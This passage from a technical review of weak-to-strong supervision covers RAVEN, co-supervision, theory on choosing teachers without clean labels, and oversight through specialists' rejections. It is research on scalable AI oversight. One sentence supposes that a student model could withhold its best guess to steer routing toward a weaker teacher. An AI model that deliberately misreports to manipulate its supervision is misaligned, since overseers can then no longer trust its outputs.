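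The two measures disagree because the baseline for PGR changes from method to method. For a method with several teachers, Jeon and colleagues use the average accuracy of that method's own teachers. On FMoW, co-supervision has a PGR of 13.24% and RAVEN with three teachers only 10.06%, although RAVEN's student is more accurate. Working backwards from these scores gives an average teacher accuracy of roughly 24% for co-supervision and 26% for RAVEN, and the lower baseline raises co-supervision's PGR.

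With the AlexNet generalists' average accuracy as the baseline for every method, average PGR is about 11% for the plain ensemble, 10% for co-supervision and 20% for RAVEN with the larger teams. On this measure, seven specialists chosen by the student's predictions did no better than three generalists with equal weights. But the difference between the ensemble and co-supervision is small compared with the variation between runs. On FMoW, co-supervision's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over the ten runs.

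The choice of baseline can even affect whether a method appears to work. In a test with three different types of network as teachers, the student's accuracy on Camelyon17 was 63.8% with co-supervision and 63.9% with RAVEN, but the PGR scores were −2.7% and 10.5%.

### The same comparison with domain-trained teachers

In another experiment, every method with several teachers used teachers trained on different sets of cameras, hospitals or years. This compares the rules for combining teachers more fairly than the earlier setup, in which RAVEN had generalists and co-supervision had specialists. Average PGR was 1.05% for co-supervision, 5.46% for the plain ensemble and 10.49% for RAVEN.

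Co-supervision scored higher than the plain ensemble on Camelyon17 (11.2% vs. 6.4%) and FMoW (7.6% vs. 6.6%). Its average was lower only because it scored −15.7% on iWildCam, where the ensemble scored 3.4%. RAVEN scored higher than both on all three datasets.

The iWildCam result is hard to interpret. The teachers in this experiment averaged 53.8% on iWildCam, ten points more than the generalists in the main experiment, although each had presumably trained on fewer cameras. Jeon and colleagues do not explain the difference. The co-supervised student scored 47.4%, not far below its 49.8% in the main experiment, so most of the fall in PGR, from 10.0% to −15.7%, comes from the higher baseline. Ending up six points less accurate than the average teacher is still a failure, but a student with a single teacher also fell short of that average, at 48.4%.

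### Familiar images and text

Co-supervision had the highest PGR on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which resemble the teachers' training data. It reached 69.54%, compared with 68.60% for RAVEN with seven teachers and 60.97% for a single teacher. This result independently supports Liu and Alahi's finding that co-supervision improves on plain training with a generalist.

But a single teacher did nearly as well with the confidence term of Burns and colleagues. It reached a PGR of 68.12%, which captured more than four fifths of co-supervision's gain, and the student's accuracy was 68.3%, compared with 68.6% under co-supervision. On the unfamiliar images, the confidence term raised average PGR only from 1.80% to 2.80%, so using several teachers helped much more there.

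The text experiments used three teachers per method. On Amazon-WILDS, the model predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a product, and the student learned from reviews by people whose reviews its teachers had not seen. With Llama models, PGR was 44.77% for co-supervision, 10.88% for a single teacher, and 74.56% for RAVEN. With a small Qwen teacher model and two larger Qwen students, co-supervision and a single teacher were about equal. Their respective PGRs were 28.32% and 30.35% for one student, and 49.80% and 49.70% for the other.

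PGR exaggerates the differences in these tests because the gaps between teacher and ceiling are small. For the Llama models, the gap was only four points of accuracy, so co-supervision's lead of 34 points in PGR corresponds to an increase in accuracy from 68.6% to just under 70%.

Co-supervision failed on medical exam questions. The teachers trained on questions from Indian exams and then labeled questions from MedQA, which come from American exams. PGR was −23.20% with a student of 7 billion parameters and −4.50% with one of 70 billion, while a single teacher gave about 18% with either. The −23.20% overstates the failure, because the smaller student was only 0.4 points less accurate than its teachers. The larger student's result is stronger evidence of failure. Its accuracy was 25.2% with co-supervision, compared with 27.6% with a single teacher and 36.4% with true labels.

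The teachers scored 25.7% on MedQA, about the same as random guessing on four-option questions. No method of selecting labels can recover much from teachers this weak. The team does not say how it divided the medical questions among the specialists, so it is unclear whether they had meaningful specialities.

Jeon and colleagues also tried eight other teacher-student pairs across their classification tasks, and co-supervision had a lower PGR than a single teacher in all eight. The difference ranged from two points, when GPT-2 taught Llama 3.1 8B, to 99 points, when it taught Qwen2.5-7B. They report no accuracies for these pairs, so readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from small gaps or different baselines. But the consistent direction suggests that the adapted method is fragile.

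### A test without the right specialists

These results are weaker evidence about specialization than they seem to be, because the new images belonged to no specialist's domain. *WILDS* uses different cameras and hospitals for training and testing, and its FMoW training images all date from before 2013. A specialist that has learned to read slides from one hospital may not be better than the other specialists on slides from another. Even if the source of every image had been known, there would have been no matching specialist to send it to.

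Camelyon17 is the clearest case. According to *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), three hospitals supply the training images, and the validation images that Jeon and colleagues used for the student all come from a fourth. The five teachers can't each have had a separate hospital, so their training data must have overlapped. The student saw images from only one hospital, so there was little reason to change teachers from one image to the next. *WILDS* notes that hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain their slides. If one training hospital's stain resembled the fourth hospital's, the teacher trained on that hospital's images would be the better choice for most of the student's images. A single weight per teacher suits this situation well, and routing each image separately only adds opportunities for error.

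The domains also differed from human experts' specialities. A cardiologist knows things about the heart that other doctors don't, but a model trained on half of the cameras or half of the reviewers learns the same task as the other teachers. Dividing the data this way leaves each teacher with fewer training examples and may not make its task much easier.

The adapted version also appears to lack the filters for doubtful labels. Jeon and colleagues describe the tree of teachers and the choice of labels but mention no step that removes labels. They say they built on the official code, which includes a simple filter, so they may have kept it without saying so. If they left it out, they tested the method without a step that had consistently helped Liu and Alahi's students.

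Still, the comparison is evidence against choosing labels by agreement with the student when nobody knows whether the specialists' training fits the new data. Someone supervising a future model could easily be in that position.

### One weight per teacher or one per example

If the teachers are real specialists, their weights should change from example to example. RAVEN learns one set of weights for all examples, so Jeon and colleagues also tried a version that learns a separate set for each. Average PGR fell from 16.09% to 11.73%, only slightly above the plain ensemble, and accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.1%. The per-example weights did worse on all three image collections, though on Camelyon17 the difference was only 0.2 points of accuracy.

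The team suggests that the larger set of weights is harder to optimize. In principle, the best solution with separate weights for each example should be at least as good as the best with one weight per teacher, because each teacher's weight could be the same for every example. But there are far more weights to learn. On Camelyon17, the student trained on about 24,400 images, so three teachers would need more than 73,000 weights instead of three.

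But better optimization might not help, because when each example has its own weights, the loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the teacher that best matches the student's prediction on that example. If the student is wrong, this favors a teacher that is wrong in the same way. The adapted co-supervision uses essentially the same rule, and the two methods' accuracies were close, at 50.1% and 49.5%. With one weight per teacher, RAVEN adds up the agreement over thousands of examples, so a teacher that shares one of the student's mistakes gains little weight unless it shares many others.

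Another variant supports this explanation. It computes the weights from the image with a small network, much like the classical gate, instead of storing separate weights for each example. Similar images then get similar weights, and the network can't easily fit a single mistake. The variant's accuracy was within half a point of ordinary RAVEN's, slightly higher on iWildCam and Camelyon17 and slightly lower on FMoW. So weights that vary with the input do no harm when a shared network computes them. They brought no real benefit here either, but the teachers in most of these experiments differed only in their random seeds and had no specialities.

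Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had a similar result in *Who Said What*, which trained a network to imitate individual eye doctors who had graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Weighting the imitated doctors equally gave an error rate of 21.86%. Learning one weight per doctor reduced it to 20.58%, while two versions with weights that depended on the image had error rates of 20.63% and 20.83%. The weights were learned from other doctors' grades instead of the student's predictions, so RAVEN's training signal can't be the only reason finer weights fail to help. Guan and colleagues expected image-dependent weights to be more useful when doctors' abilities and working conditions varied more.

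*Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) reports that, with few examples, a model that assumes each annotator's pattern of mistakes is the same for every example did better than models that let the pattern vary. The more flexible models may have had too much to learn from so little data.

A middle option between these extremes is to learn one weight per teacher for each domain. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on several annotators' answers while estimating each annotator's reliability. Its basic method gives each annotator one reliability score. When the data came from several tasks, it learned a separate score for each annotator on each task, which required only nine numbers for three annotators and three tasks. This version beat ordinary training on the same labels in every configuration tested. However, it requires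 knowing which task each example belongs to. The experiment also didn't include a version with one score per annotator, so it doesn't show how much the separate scores contributed.

### Why the best teacher wins, and when it would not

It may seem surprising that RAVEN can find the best teacher without a single true label. Jeon and colleagues explain it with an argument that depends on one main assumption, which is that the teachers' average usually gives the same answer as the best teacher. At first, the student learns from equally weighted teachers and comes to imitate their average. If the average resembles the best teacher, then so does the student. The best teacher therefore has the lowest C, and RAVEN raises its weight. The student then moves even closer to that teacher, and the process continues. (The argument also assumes that at least the best teacher is highly confident in its answers.)

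The assumption is reasonable for copies of one model that differ in overall quality. It can hold even when good teachers are in the minority, as long as the others' mistakes are scattered across the wrong answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated one annotator who was right 90% of the time and two who were right only 10% of the time. On questions with four options, the correct answer receives about 37% of the labels, while each wrong option receives about 21%. On one such set of questions, their method estimated the reliable annotator's score at 0.84 and the other two annotators' scores at 0.02.

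With specialists, the assumption fails for the same reason that voting does, because teachers outside the domain can share a mistake. For example, on a chemistry question with four options, a chemist might give the correct answer a probability of 0.97 while two other teachers both give the same wrong answer 0.97. If each teacher spreads the remaining 0.03 evenly over the other options, the average gives the correct answer 0.33 and the wrong one 0.65. A student that has learned to imitate this average gives the same probabilities, so C is about 1.2 for the chemist and 0.5 for each of the other two. On this question, RAVEN's rule therefore takes weight away from the only teacher who is right.

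Even if the mistakes were scattered, a single weight per teacher could not capture how a specialist's accuracy varies by subject. Suppose each of four specialists is right 90% of the time in its own quarter of the examples and 30% of the time elsewhere. Each is then right 45% of the time overall, so no teacher is better than the others. Giving all the weight to one of them would produce labels that are 45% accurate, compared with 90% for oracle routing. Equal weights might do better than one teacher, but they would still give a chemistry specialist the same weight on chemistry questions as on history questions.

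The warm-up would also have few examples. If these four specialists' answers are independent, all four are right on only 2.4% of the examples (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The only other examples in the warm-up would be those on which all four chose the same wrong answer. If each specialist can name only the classes in its own domain, they never agree, so the warm-up has no examples.

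## What can be learned about a teacher without true labels

Co-supervised learning and RAVEN have no true labels to check teachers against, so both judge teachers by how well their labels match the student's predictions. Li and Cai (2026) proved in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for a simplified kind of student, even unlimited unlabeled data can't always identify the best teacher, but a modest number of clean labels (labels known to be correct) can. They also showed that the best teacher may not be the most accurate one.

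### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

A student can copy a teacher's mistakes only if it can represent the pattern behind them. Suppose a student whose only input is a house's size learns to estimate prices from teachers' valuations. Teacher 1 values odd-numbered houses €30,000 too high and even-numbered ones €30,000 too low. Teacher 2 values every house €10,000 too high. With prices in thousands of euros, teacher 1's average squared error is 900 and teacher 2's is 100.

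But the student can't use house numbers, so when it trains on teacher 1, the teacher's mistakes cancel out over many houses and the student learns the right average price for each size. Teacher 2 is more accurate than teacher 1, but a student trained on it gives estimates that are €10,000 too high.

Li and Cai's formulas describe this split. Write a teacher's labels as f + e, where f is the true answer and e is the teacher's error. Let Pe be the part of the error that the student can represent and Qe the rest. If ‖·‖² stands for the average square over all examples, then

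teacher's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error that would remain if the student trained on correct labels. The student inherits Pe in full and filters out Qe, so it beats its teacher when ‖Qe‖² is greater than A. Suppose that house prices also depend on things other than size, which makes A equal to 50. The student's error is then 50 with teacher 1 and 150 with teacher 2.

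Mixing the teachers raises the same problem. The mixed valuations are most accurate when teacher 1 has a weight of 0.1 and teacher 2 a weight of 0.9, which gives an error of 90, lower than either teacher's. But the student inherits nine tenths of teacher 2's overestimate, so its error is 50 + 81 = 131, compared with 50 if it trained on teacher 1 alone. Li and Cai proved that choosing weights for accuracy can multiply the avoidable part of the student's error (the part above A) by any factor, however large.

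More accurate labels may not help the student at all. Suppose two other teachers both value every house €10,000 too high. They also make errors of €30,000 that depend on the house number, and these errors go in opposite directions for the two teachers. Averaging their valuations cancels the €30,000 errors and cuts the labels' average squared error from 1,000 to 100. The student's error stays at 150, because the student would have filtered out those errors anyway.

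Choosing the teacher that its student improves on most is also unreliable. A very bad teacher leaves the most room for improvement, and its student may still be worse than the other teachers' students.

### Disagreement as a clue

When a student filters out some of its teacher's errors, its predictions differ from the labels it trained on. The average squared difference is called the misfit, and measuring it takes no clean labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that if the student is able to represent the true answers, then

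student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

For example, if the teacher's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1. Of all the functions the student can learn, which include the truth, training finds the one closest to the teacher's labels. The teacher, the student and the truth then form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. This proof requires that the student can also learn any blend of two functions it can learn, which holds when training changes only a final linear layer.

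Charikar and colleagues turned the result into a rule for choosing among students after training one per teacher. The rule picks the student for which the teacher's error minus the misfit is smallest. They tested it on predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, with eight small transformers of different sizes as teachers. It chose the student with the lowest true error, 1.071; the others' errors ranged from 1.120 to 1.240. But that student's teacher was also the largest of the eight, so many people would have picked that student without the rule.

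The rule also requires each teacher's true error, which takes clean labels to measure. Misfit alone is not enough, because the student may disagree with a label that is right. When Charikar and colleagues had the stronger model teach the weaker one instead, the misfit matched the accuracy that the student lost. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theory to classification, with an extra error term for students that don't meet the blending requirement.

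Comparing the models before training gives another clue. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. They measured similarity as the agreement between two models' answers beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. (Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions.)

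Students improved less when they were more similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Differences in accuracy account for much of this. When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which is still clearly different from zero but much less useful for choosing a teacher. Their similarity measure also requires some clean labels, because its correction for chance depends on both models' accuracies.

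Students may gain more from dissimilar teachers because those teachers know things that the students don't. To test this, Goel and colleagues trained a second copy of each student on true labels and compared its mistakes with the teacher's. When the teacher was wrong and this copy was right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it was drawing on knowledge of its own. When the teacher was right and the copy was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was still right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute the second result to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely make identical mistakes.

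If a teacher can add knowledge, the usual ceiling for PGR is too low. Students trained on true labels averaged 86.3% accuracy, but a student that also answered correctly wherever its teacher did would have reached 89.2%. Specialists could raise this limit further if each correctly answers some questions that the others miss.

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) give a theoretical account of how a narrow teacher can complement a broad student. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes vocabulary and grammar, which are useful only for that language, and reasoning, which is harder to learn but useful for many tasks.

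In the mathematical version, the correct output is the sum of two functions, one easy to learn and one hard, which depend on different directions in the input. The teacher is a two-layer network that starts from random weights. After one training step on correct labels, it has learned the easy direction but not the hard one. It then labels new examples for a student that already learned the hard direction in pretraining. After one training step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both directions.

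A specialist with a narrow skill can be a good teacher even if it does poorly on the whole task, as long as the student already has the skills the specialist lacks. But Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the specialist's labels can make the student forget the hard skill, which those labels don't demonstrate.

### Two worlds with the same unlabeled data

None of these clues can identify the best teacher in every case. Li and Cai proved this with an example in which the same unlabeled data are compatible with two different sets of true labels.

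Every input has three features, u, z and v. Each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The student can use u and z but not v. The two teachers give these labels:

- Teacher 1: 2u + z + v
- Teacher 2: −2u + z − v

A student trained on teacher 1's labels learns to predict 2u + z, and one trained on teacher 2's labels learns to predict −2u + z. The true answer is u/2 + v in world A and −u/2 − v in world B. The inputs, the teachers' labels and the students' predictions are the same in both worlds.

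In world A, teacher 1's label differs from the truth by 1.5u + z. The features are independent, so the average squared error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. The student's prediction differs from the truth by 1.5u + z − v, which gives 4.25. The student does worse than teacher 1 because it can't use v, the one feature that this teacher handles perfectly. The same calculation gives the other errors:

| | World A | World B |
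|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of teacher 1's student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training on teacher 1 | −1 | +3 |
| Teacher 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of teacher 2's student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from training on teacher 2 | +3 | −1 |
| Best weights for teachers 1 and 2 | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

If teacher 1 has weight t, the student predicts (4t − 2)u + z. In world A the true answer contains u/2, so the best t makes 4t − 2 equal to 1/2, which gives t = 5/8. In world B the coefficient of u should be −1/2, so the best t is 3/8. The best weights for each world reduce the student's error to 2, while the other world's weights give an error of 3.

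Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds. Li and Cai proved that no method without clean labels can guarantee a smaller expected loss than this 0.25, however much unlabeled data it uses. Any such method for deciding whether to train on teacher 1 at all also has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two worlds.

Measuring misfit doesn't settle the question either. Each student differs from its teacher only by v or −v, so the misfit is 1 in both worlds, but the gain is −1 in one and +3 in the other. This doesn't contradict the inequality of Charikar and colleagues, who assume that the student can represent the truth, which it can't here. If it could, the gain would be known, but the best weights might not be. For example, with true answers of u/2 and −u/2, every gain is the same in both worlds, but the best weights still switch.

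In both of the original worlds, the more accurate teacher also produces the better student, so knowing the teachers' accuracies would solve the problem. Li and Cai constructed another pair of worlds in which it would not. Both teachers have an error of 5 in both worlds, but one teacher's student has an error of 4.83 and the other's has 7.5, and the teacher with the better student is different in each world. Even knowing exactly how the teachers were trained would not help.

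A teacher's label is the true answer plus that teacher's error. If we add a quantity to the true answers and subtract it from every teacher's error, the labels stay the same. Comparing teachers' labels therefore shows how their errors differ but not any error they all share.

Extra assumptions can partly make up for the lack of true labels. Methods that infer teachers' reliability from their agreement usually assume that the teachers make mistakes independently. Li and Cai found that choosing weights for a student instead requires assuming that each teacher's errors are uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the other teachers. With at least three teachers, unlabeled data then determine everything except one number. But unlabeled data can't confirm this assumption, which would probably be false for specialists who make the same plausible mistake outside their domains.

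### How many clean labels settle the choice

If worlds A and B were the only possibilities, one clean label would be enough to tell which one is true. For example, when u = 1 and v = 1, the true answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B.

The truth could usually be almost anything, but choosing the weights in this example requires only one number. That number is how strongly the true answer depends on u, because the two students' predictions differ by 4u. It is 0.5 in world A and −0.5 in world B, and can be estimated by multiplying each clean label by its value of u and averaging. With n clean labels, the expected excess loss over the best weights is 1/n. Weights chosen using more than four labels therefore do better on average than equal weights, and 20 labels reduce the expected excess loss to 0.05.

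With more teachers, there are more numbers to estimate. Li and Cai's general bound is

expected loss ≤ v²d / n

where d is the number of independent differences among the students' predictions and v² is an upper limit on the average squared value of a clean label. (This v has nothing to do with the feature in the example.) With m teachers, d is at most m − 1. For eight teachers and a v² of 1, an expected loss of 0.05 takes at most 7 / 0.05 = 140 clean labels. The size of the student's internal representation makes no difference, so a student with thousands of features needs no more labels than one with ten. Li and Cai also proved that in the worst case no method can reduce the number by more than a constant factor.

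Fewer labels are needed when the best weighting puts all the weight on a single teacher, as it might with a specialist in its own domain. In Li and Cai's simulations with 512 teachers, the loss in this case was about 7 times the ratio of the noise variance to n, compared with 511 times that ratio when the best weights were spread over all the teachers.

Checking whether training on each teacher would help at all is a separate task, and the number of clean labels it takes depends on how similar the gains are across teachers. In one set of simulations, getting every answer right 90% of the time took roughly 100 clean labels when the question was the same for all the teachers, whether there were 2 or 256 of them. When the questions were independent, it took 175 labels for 2 teachers and 749 for 256.

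Clean labels can also train the student directly, so the teachers are worth using only while such labels are scarce. Suppose the best mixture of teachers leaves an avoidable error of 0.5, the labels' noise variance is 1, and the student would have to learn roughly 500 independent quantities from clean labels alone. By Li and Cai's formula, the break-even point is then about 1,000 clean labels. With fewer, it is better to use them to choose among the teachers.

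These numbers apply only to a simplified setting. The theory is about squared error, whereas most of the experiments with specialists involve classification. It also assumes a linear learner, such as a final layer on top of a fixed network, with the same training settings for every mixture of teachers. Full fine-tuning of a language model doesn't meet these assumptions. The theory gives each teacher one weight for all examples, as in the main version of RAVEN, so it doesn't directly cover routing.

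All of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how often accuracy is misleading in practice. In one artificial group of teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they followed a pattern. The impossibility argument probably holds more widely than the label counts, because the same labels can fit different truths whatever kind of student trains on them.

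### When routing by agreement corrects itself

Measuring agreement with the student takes only unlabeled data, so a rule that relies on it must make the same choices in both of Li and Cai's worlds. If the student trains on teacher 1 first, it predicts 2u + z. This prediction is always 1 away from teacher 1's label and either 3 or 5 away from teacher 2's, so the rule picks teacher 1 for every example. For the same reason, the rule always picks teacher 2 if the student trains on teacher 2 first. In either case, the first teacher is the better one in only one of the two worlds.

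In classification, the student sometimes doesn't learn the first teacher's mistakes. Suppose the student can't tell apart 100 photographs of chanterelles, an edible mushroom, and so gives them all the same label. A generalist labels 60 correctly and mistakes the other 40 for the jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous species. The student learns the more common label and predicts "chanterelle" for all 100.

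Two specialists then label the photographs, one trained on edible mushrooms and the other on poisonous ones. The edible-mushroom specialist gives "chanterelle" a probability of 0.9 and "jack-o'-lantern" 0.05, and the poisonous-mushroom specialist does the reverse. With equal prior weights, Liu and Alahi's rule gives the edible-mushroom specialist a weight of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. The rule chooses that specialist every time, and the number of correct labels rises from 60 to 100.

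Suppose the generalist labels only 40 of the 100 photographs correctly and labels the other 60 "jack-o'-lantern". The student then predicts "jack-o'-lantern" for all 100, so the rule chooses the poisonous-mushroom specialist, and the number of correct labels falls from 40 to zero. Later rounds repeat the mistake, as with the misrouted malamute.

A generalist that is usually wrong doesn't always cause this. If its 60 mistakes were divided evenly among three species, "chanterelle" would still be the most common label, with 40 photographs against 20 for each of the others. The student would then predict "chanterelle" for all 100 photographs, and routing would correct every mistake. This works when the correct label is the most common one among examples that the student can't tell apart. Even when it isn't, routing can recover if the student's wrong answer still leads to the right specialist,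 as it did when the student confused two breeds of terrier.

Agreement between the student and the chosen specialist can't reveal a locked-in mistake, since they agree on every photograph whether all 100 labels are right or all are wrong. A single clean label from this group would reveal it. RAVEN's warm-up avoids relying on one first teacher but can't remove a mistake that all the teachers share. Liu and Alahi did not measure how often mistakes become locked in, so the mushroom example shows only how it could happen.

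Goel and colleagues found that students improve more with teachers unlike themselves. This is compatible with choosing teachers by agreement, since the study compared whole models, while a routing rule compares teachers on one example at a time. But a specialist can help most on questions where it knows something the student doesn't, and the two will often disagree on those questions. The rule may then pass over the specialist, as in the violin sketch example.

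Routing by agreement also assumes that the student reports its best guess, because a student that withheld it could cause the rule to choose a weaker specialist.

### Clean labels in every domain

Routing by domain probably needs clean labels in every domain to be reliable. This is an inference from Li and Cai's argument, since they analyzed only weights that are the same for all examples.

Suppose someone has clean labels for chemistry questions but none for history questions. The specialists' labels, the student's predictions and the clean chemistry labels could all be the same even if the true history answers were different, so they can't prove which specialist to trust on history. A specialist's good record in chemistry doesn't show that it is accurate in history, because specialists are useful only when their accuracy differs between domains.

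Separate weights for each domain would also require more clean labels. With eight specialists, a single set of weights has at most seven numbers to estimate, while separate sets for eight domains have up to 56. By the same formula as before, the number of labels that guarantees an expected loss of 0.05 would rise from 140 to 1,120. The number actually needed could be much lower if one specialist is clearly the best in each domain.

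A random sample of clean labels might include none from a small domain. If a domain contains 1% of the examples, 100 random labels have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing it. Li and Cai found the same effect for rare groups of inputs, where a large error can remain even though the teachers' overall statistics look unchanged. Setting aside some clean labels for each domain would prevent this, but only if someone can identify the domains in advance.

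Outside knowledge about the specialists could replace some of these labels. A hospital doesn't have to test a cardiologist on every kind of heart disease if examiners have already done so. But the examiners needed correct answers to mark their tests, so true labels were still used at an earlier stage.

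## Human specialists who can only rule answers out

Choosing among weak teachers requires clean labels in every domain, but nobody can supply them for some questions. A patient's symptoms might point to a disease of the heart, lungs, nerves or blood, and no single doctor may know all four fields well enough to identify it. A cardiologist can still be sure that the disease is not cardiac. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such rejections and use the result to improve the system. They presented a revised version, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

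A complementary label marks an answer as wrong. Researchers first studied these labels to save money, because annotators can often rule out a class more easily than they can pick the right one. Yin and colleagues are interested in them because a human expert may only be able to rule answers out.

### One random specialist per question

Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, a computer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field. A yes gives an ordinary true label, while a no gives a complementary label, which only rules that answer out.

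With 400 questions of four options each, about 100 will happen to reach the specialist whose option is correct and get a yes, while the other 300 will get a no.

Under Liu and Alahi's rule, an example sent to the wrong specialist usually gets a wrong label. When specialists only rule answers out, one from the wrong field still gives a correct label, though a less informative one, so nobody has to know a question's domain in advance.

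### From rejections to an accuracy score

Let A be the system's true accuracy. Among the questions with a rejection, let q be the share on which the system did not choose the rejected option. If the system is right, it has avoided that option. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and the chance that the specialist rejected that same option is 1/(K − 1). Therefore

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

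and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.9, the accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. A q of 0.9 means the system gave the rejected answer on 10 questions out of 100. Random rejections catch a third of its mistakes, so it must have made about 30 mistakes in total. A system that guesses at random has a q of 0.75, for which the formula correctly gives 25%.

The estimate is unbiased, so it equals the true accuracy on average over many samples, but a small sample can give an impossible result, such as a negative accuracy when q is below two thirds. The formula is a special case of one in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (2018), which already proposed validating models without true labels. Yin and colleagues' contribution is to have specialists rule answers out and to use their labels to oversee systems that no single expert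 can check.

### Why the choice is random

The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be the rejected one. A learned router would break this assumption, because it would send each question to the field that looks most likely. When it chose the wrong field, the specialist would reject a tempting option, and AI systems tend to choose tempting options when they make mistakes. In the example with 30 mistakes, the specialists might catch 15 of them instead of 10. That would lower q to 0.85 and the estimate to 55%, although the true accuracy is 70%.

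Rejecting only absurd options would cause the opposite error. If the rejections caught just 3 of the 30 mistakes, the estimate would be 91%.

A good router would also choose the right specialist more often on easy questions. The true labels would then come mostly from easy questions and the rejections mostly from hard ones, so neither group would represent the full set of questions.

People don't reject options at random when they have a choice. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed crowd workers photographs, each with four randomly selected labels, and asked them to pick a wrong label. For one set of photographs, the workers tended to pick "airplane" and "automobile". For another, they tended to pick familiar words like "pizza" over less familiar ones like "cardigan". Yin and colleagues avoid this problem by having the computer choose the only option each specialist judges.

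Wrong labels don't have to be equally likely to be rejected, as long as the odds are known. Wang and colleagues correct for uneven rejections using the probability that each wrong label is rejected for each true class. By the same logic, a router could favor promising specialists if it gave every specialist some chance of being asked and recorded those chances. A caught mistake would then count for more if the router had been unlikely to catch it.

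Uneven rejections can even be better for training than uniform ones. In *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes*, Mai, Chiang and colleagues (2026) used a model that reads images and text to rule out labels for photographs in 100 classes. They grouped photographs that looked alike and gave each group its own fixed set of four labels to choose from, so a rejected label also carried information about the group. A classifier trained on these rejections reached 47% accuracy, compared with 6% for one trained on uniformly random, error-free rejections and 36% for one trained on the same model's direct answers. However, the method also used five true labels per class to estimate the odds.

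### The price of a rejection

Estimates from rejections vary more from sample to sample, because each caught mistake stands for several others. With n labels, the variance of the estimate is A(1 − A)/n for true labels and (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n for rejections. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of rejections that are worth one true label:

1 + (K − 2)/A

With four options, the number of rejections needed is 5 for a system that is right half the time and 3.5 for one that is right 80% of the time. With K options, it can never be less than K − 1, which is 3 here. It rises steeply with the number of options, reaching 11 for ten options at 80% accuracy.

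Yin and colleagues combine the two kinds of label by estimating an accuracy from each and averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the one with the smaller variance. In the example with 400 questions, if a system's accuracy is 80%, the estimate from the 100 true labels has a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and the estimate from the 300 rejections has a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The weighted average has a standard deviation of 2.9 points. A second method, based on maximum likelihood, gave almost the same results in their experiments.

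### Tests with simulated specialists

No human specialists took part in the experiments. Yin and colleagues generated all the labels from answer keys, so every rejection was correct and random. They tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano on mathematics and GPT-5-nano on the other benchmarks in the table below.

The table shows the estimated accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the average standard deviation within a run. The combined estimate adds K − 1 rejections for each true label, or 2,700 in total on MMLU-Pro, a test of many academic subjects. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is small, so the team used 120 labels there instead of 300.

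| Benchmark | Options | All true labels | 300 true labels | 300 rejections | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 78.0 | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA | 4 | 92.7 | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA | 4 | 59.5 | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2 | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 5 | 83.9 | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

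Adding the rejections reduced the standard deviation by about a quarter on most of the tests. The combined estimate was off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 points for the true labels alone. The team also tried rejections alone, with enough to match the precision of the true labels. Those estimates were off by two to four points on all five tests, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

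These benchmarks test the statistics but not the division of labor among specialists, because their answer options don't correspond to specialists' fields. On a mathematics question, for example, option C is just another number, so no specialist is responsible for it.

Two other tests are closer to the intended use. In EDINET-Bench, the system reads a Japanese company's financial report and names its industry from 16 options, so each option could be assigned to an analyst who covers that industry. In Medical Abstracts, it sorts summaries of medical papers by type of disease.

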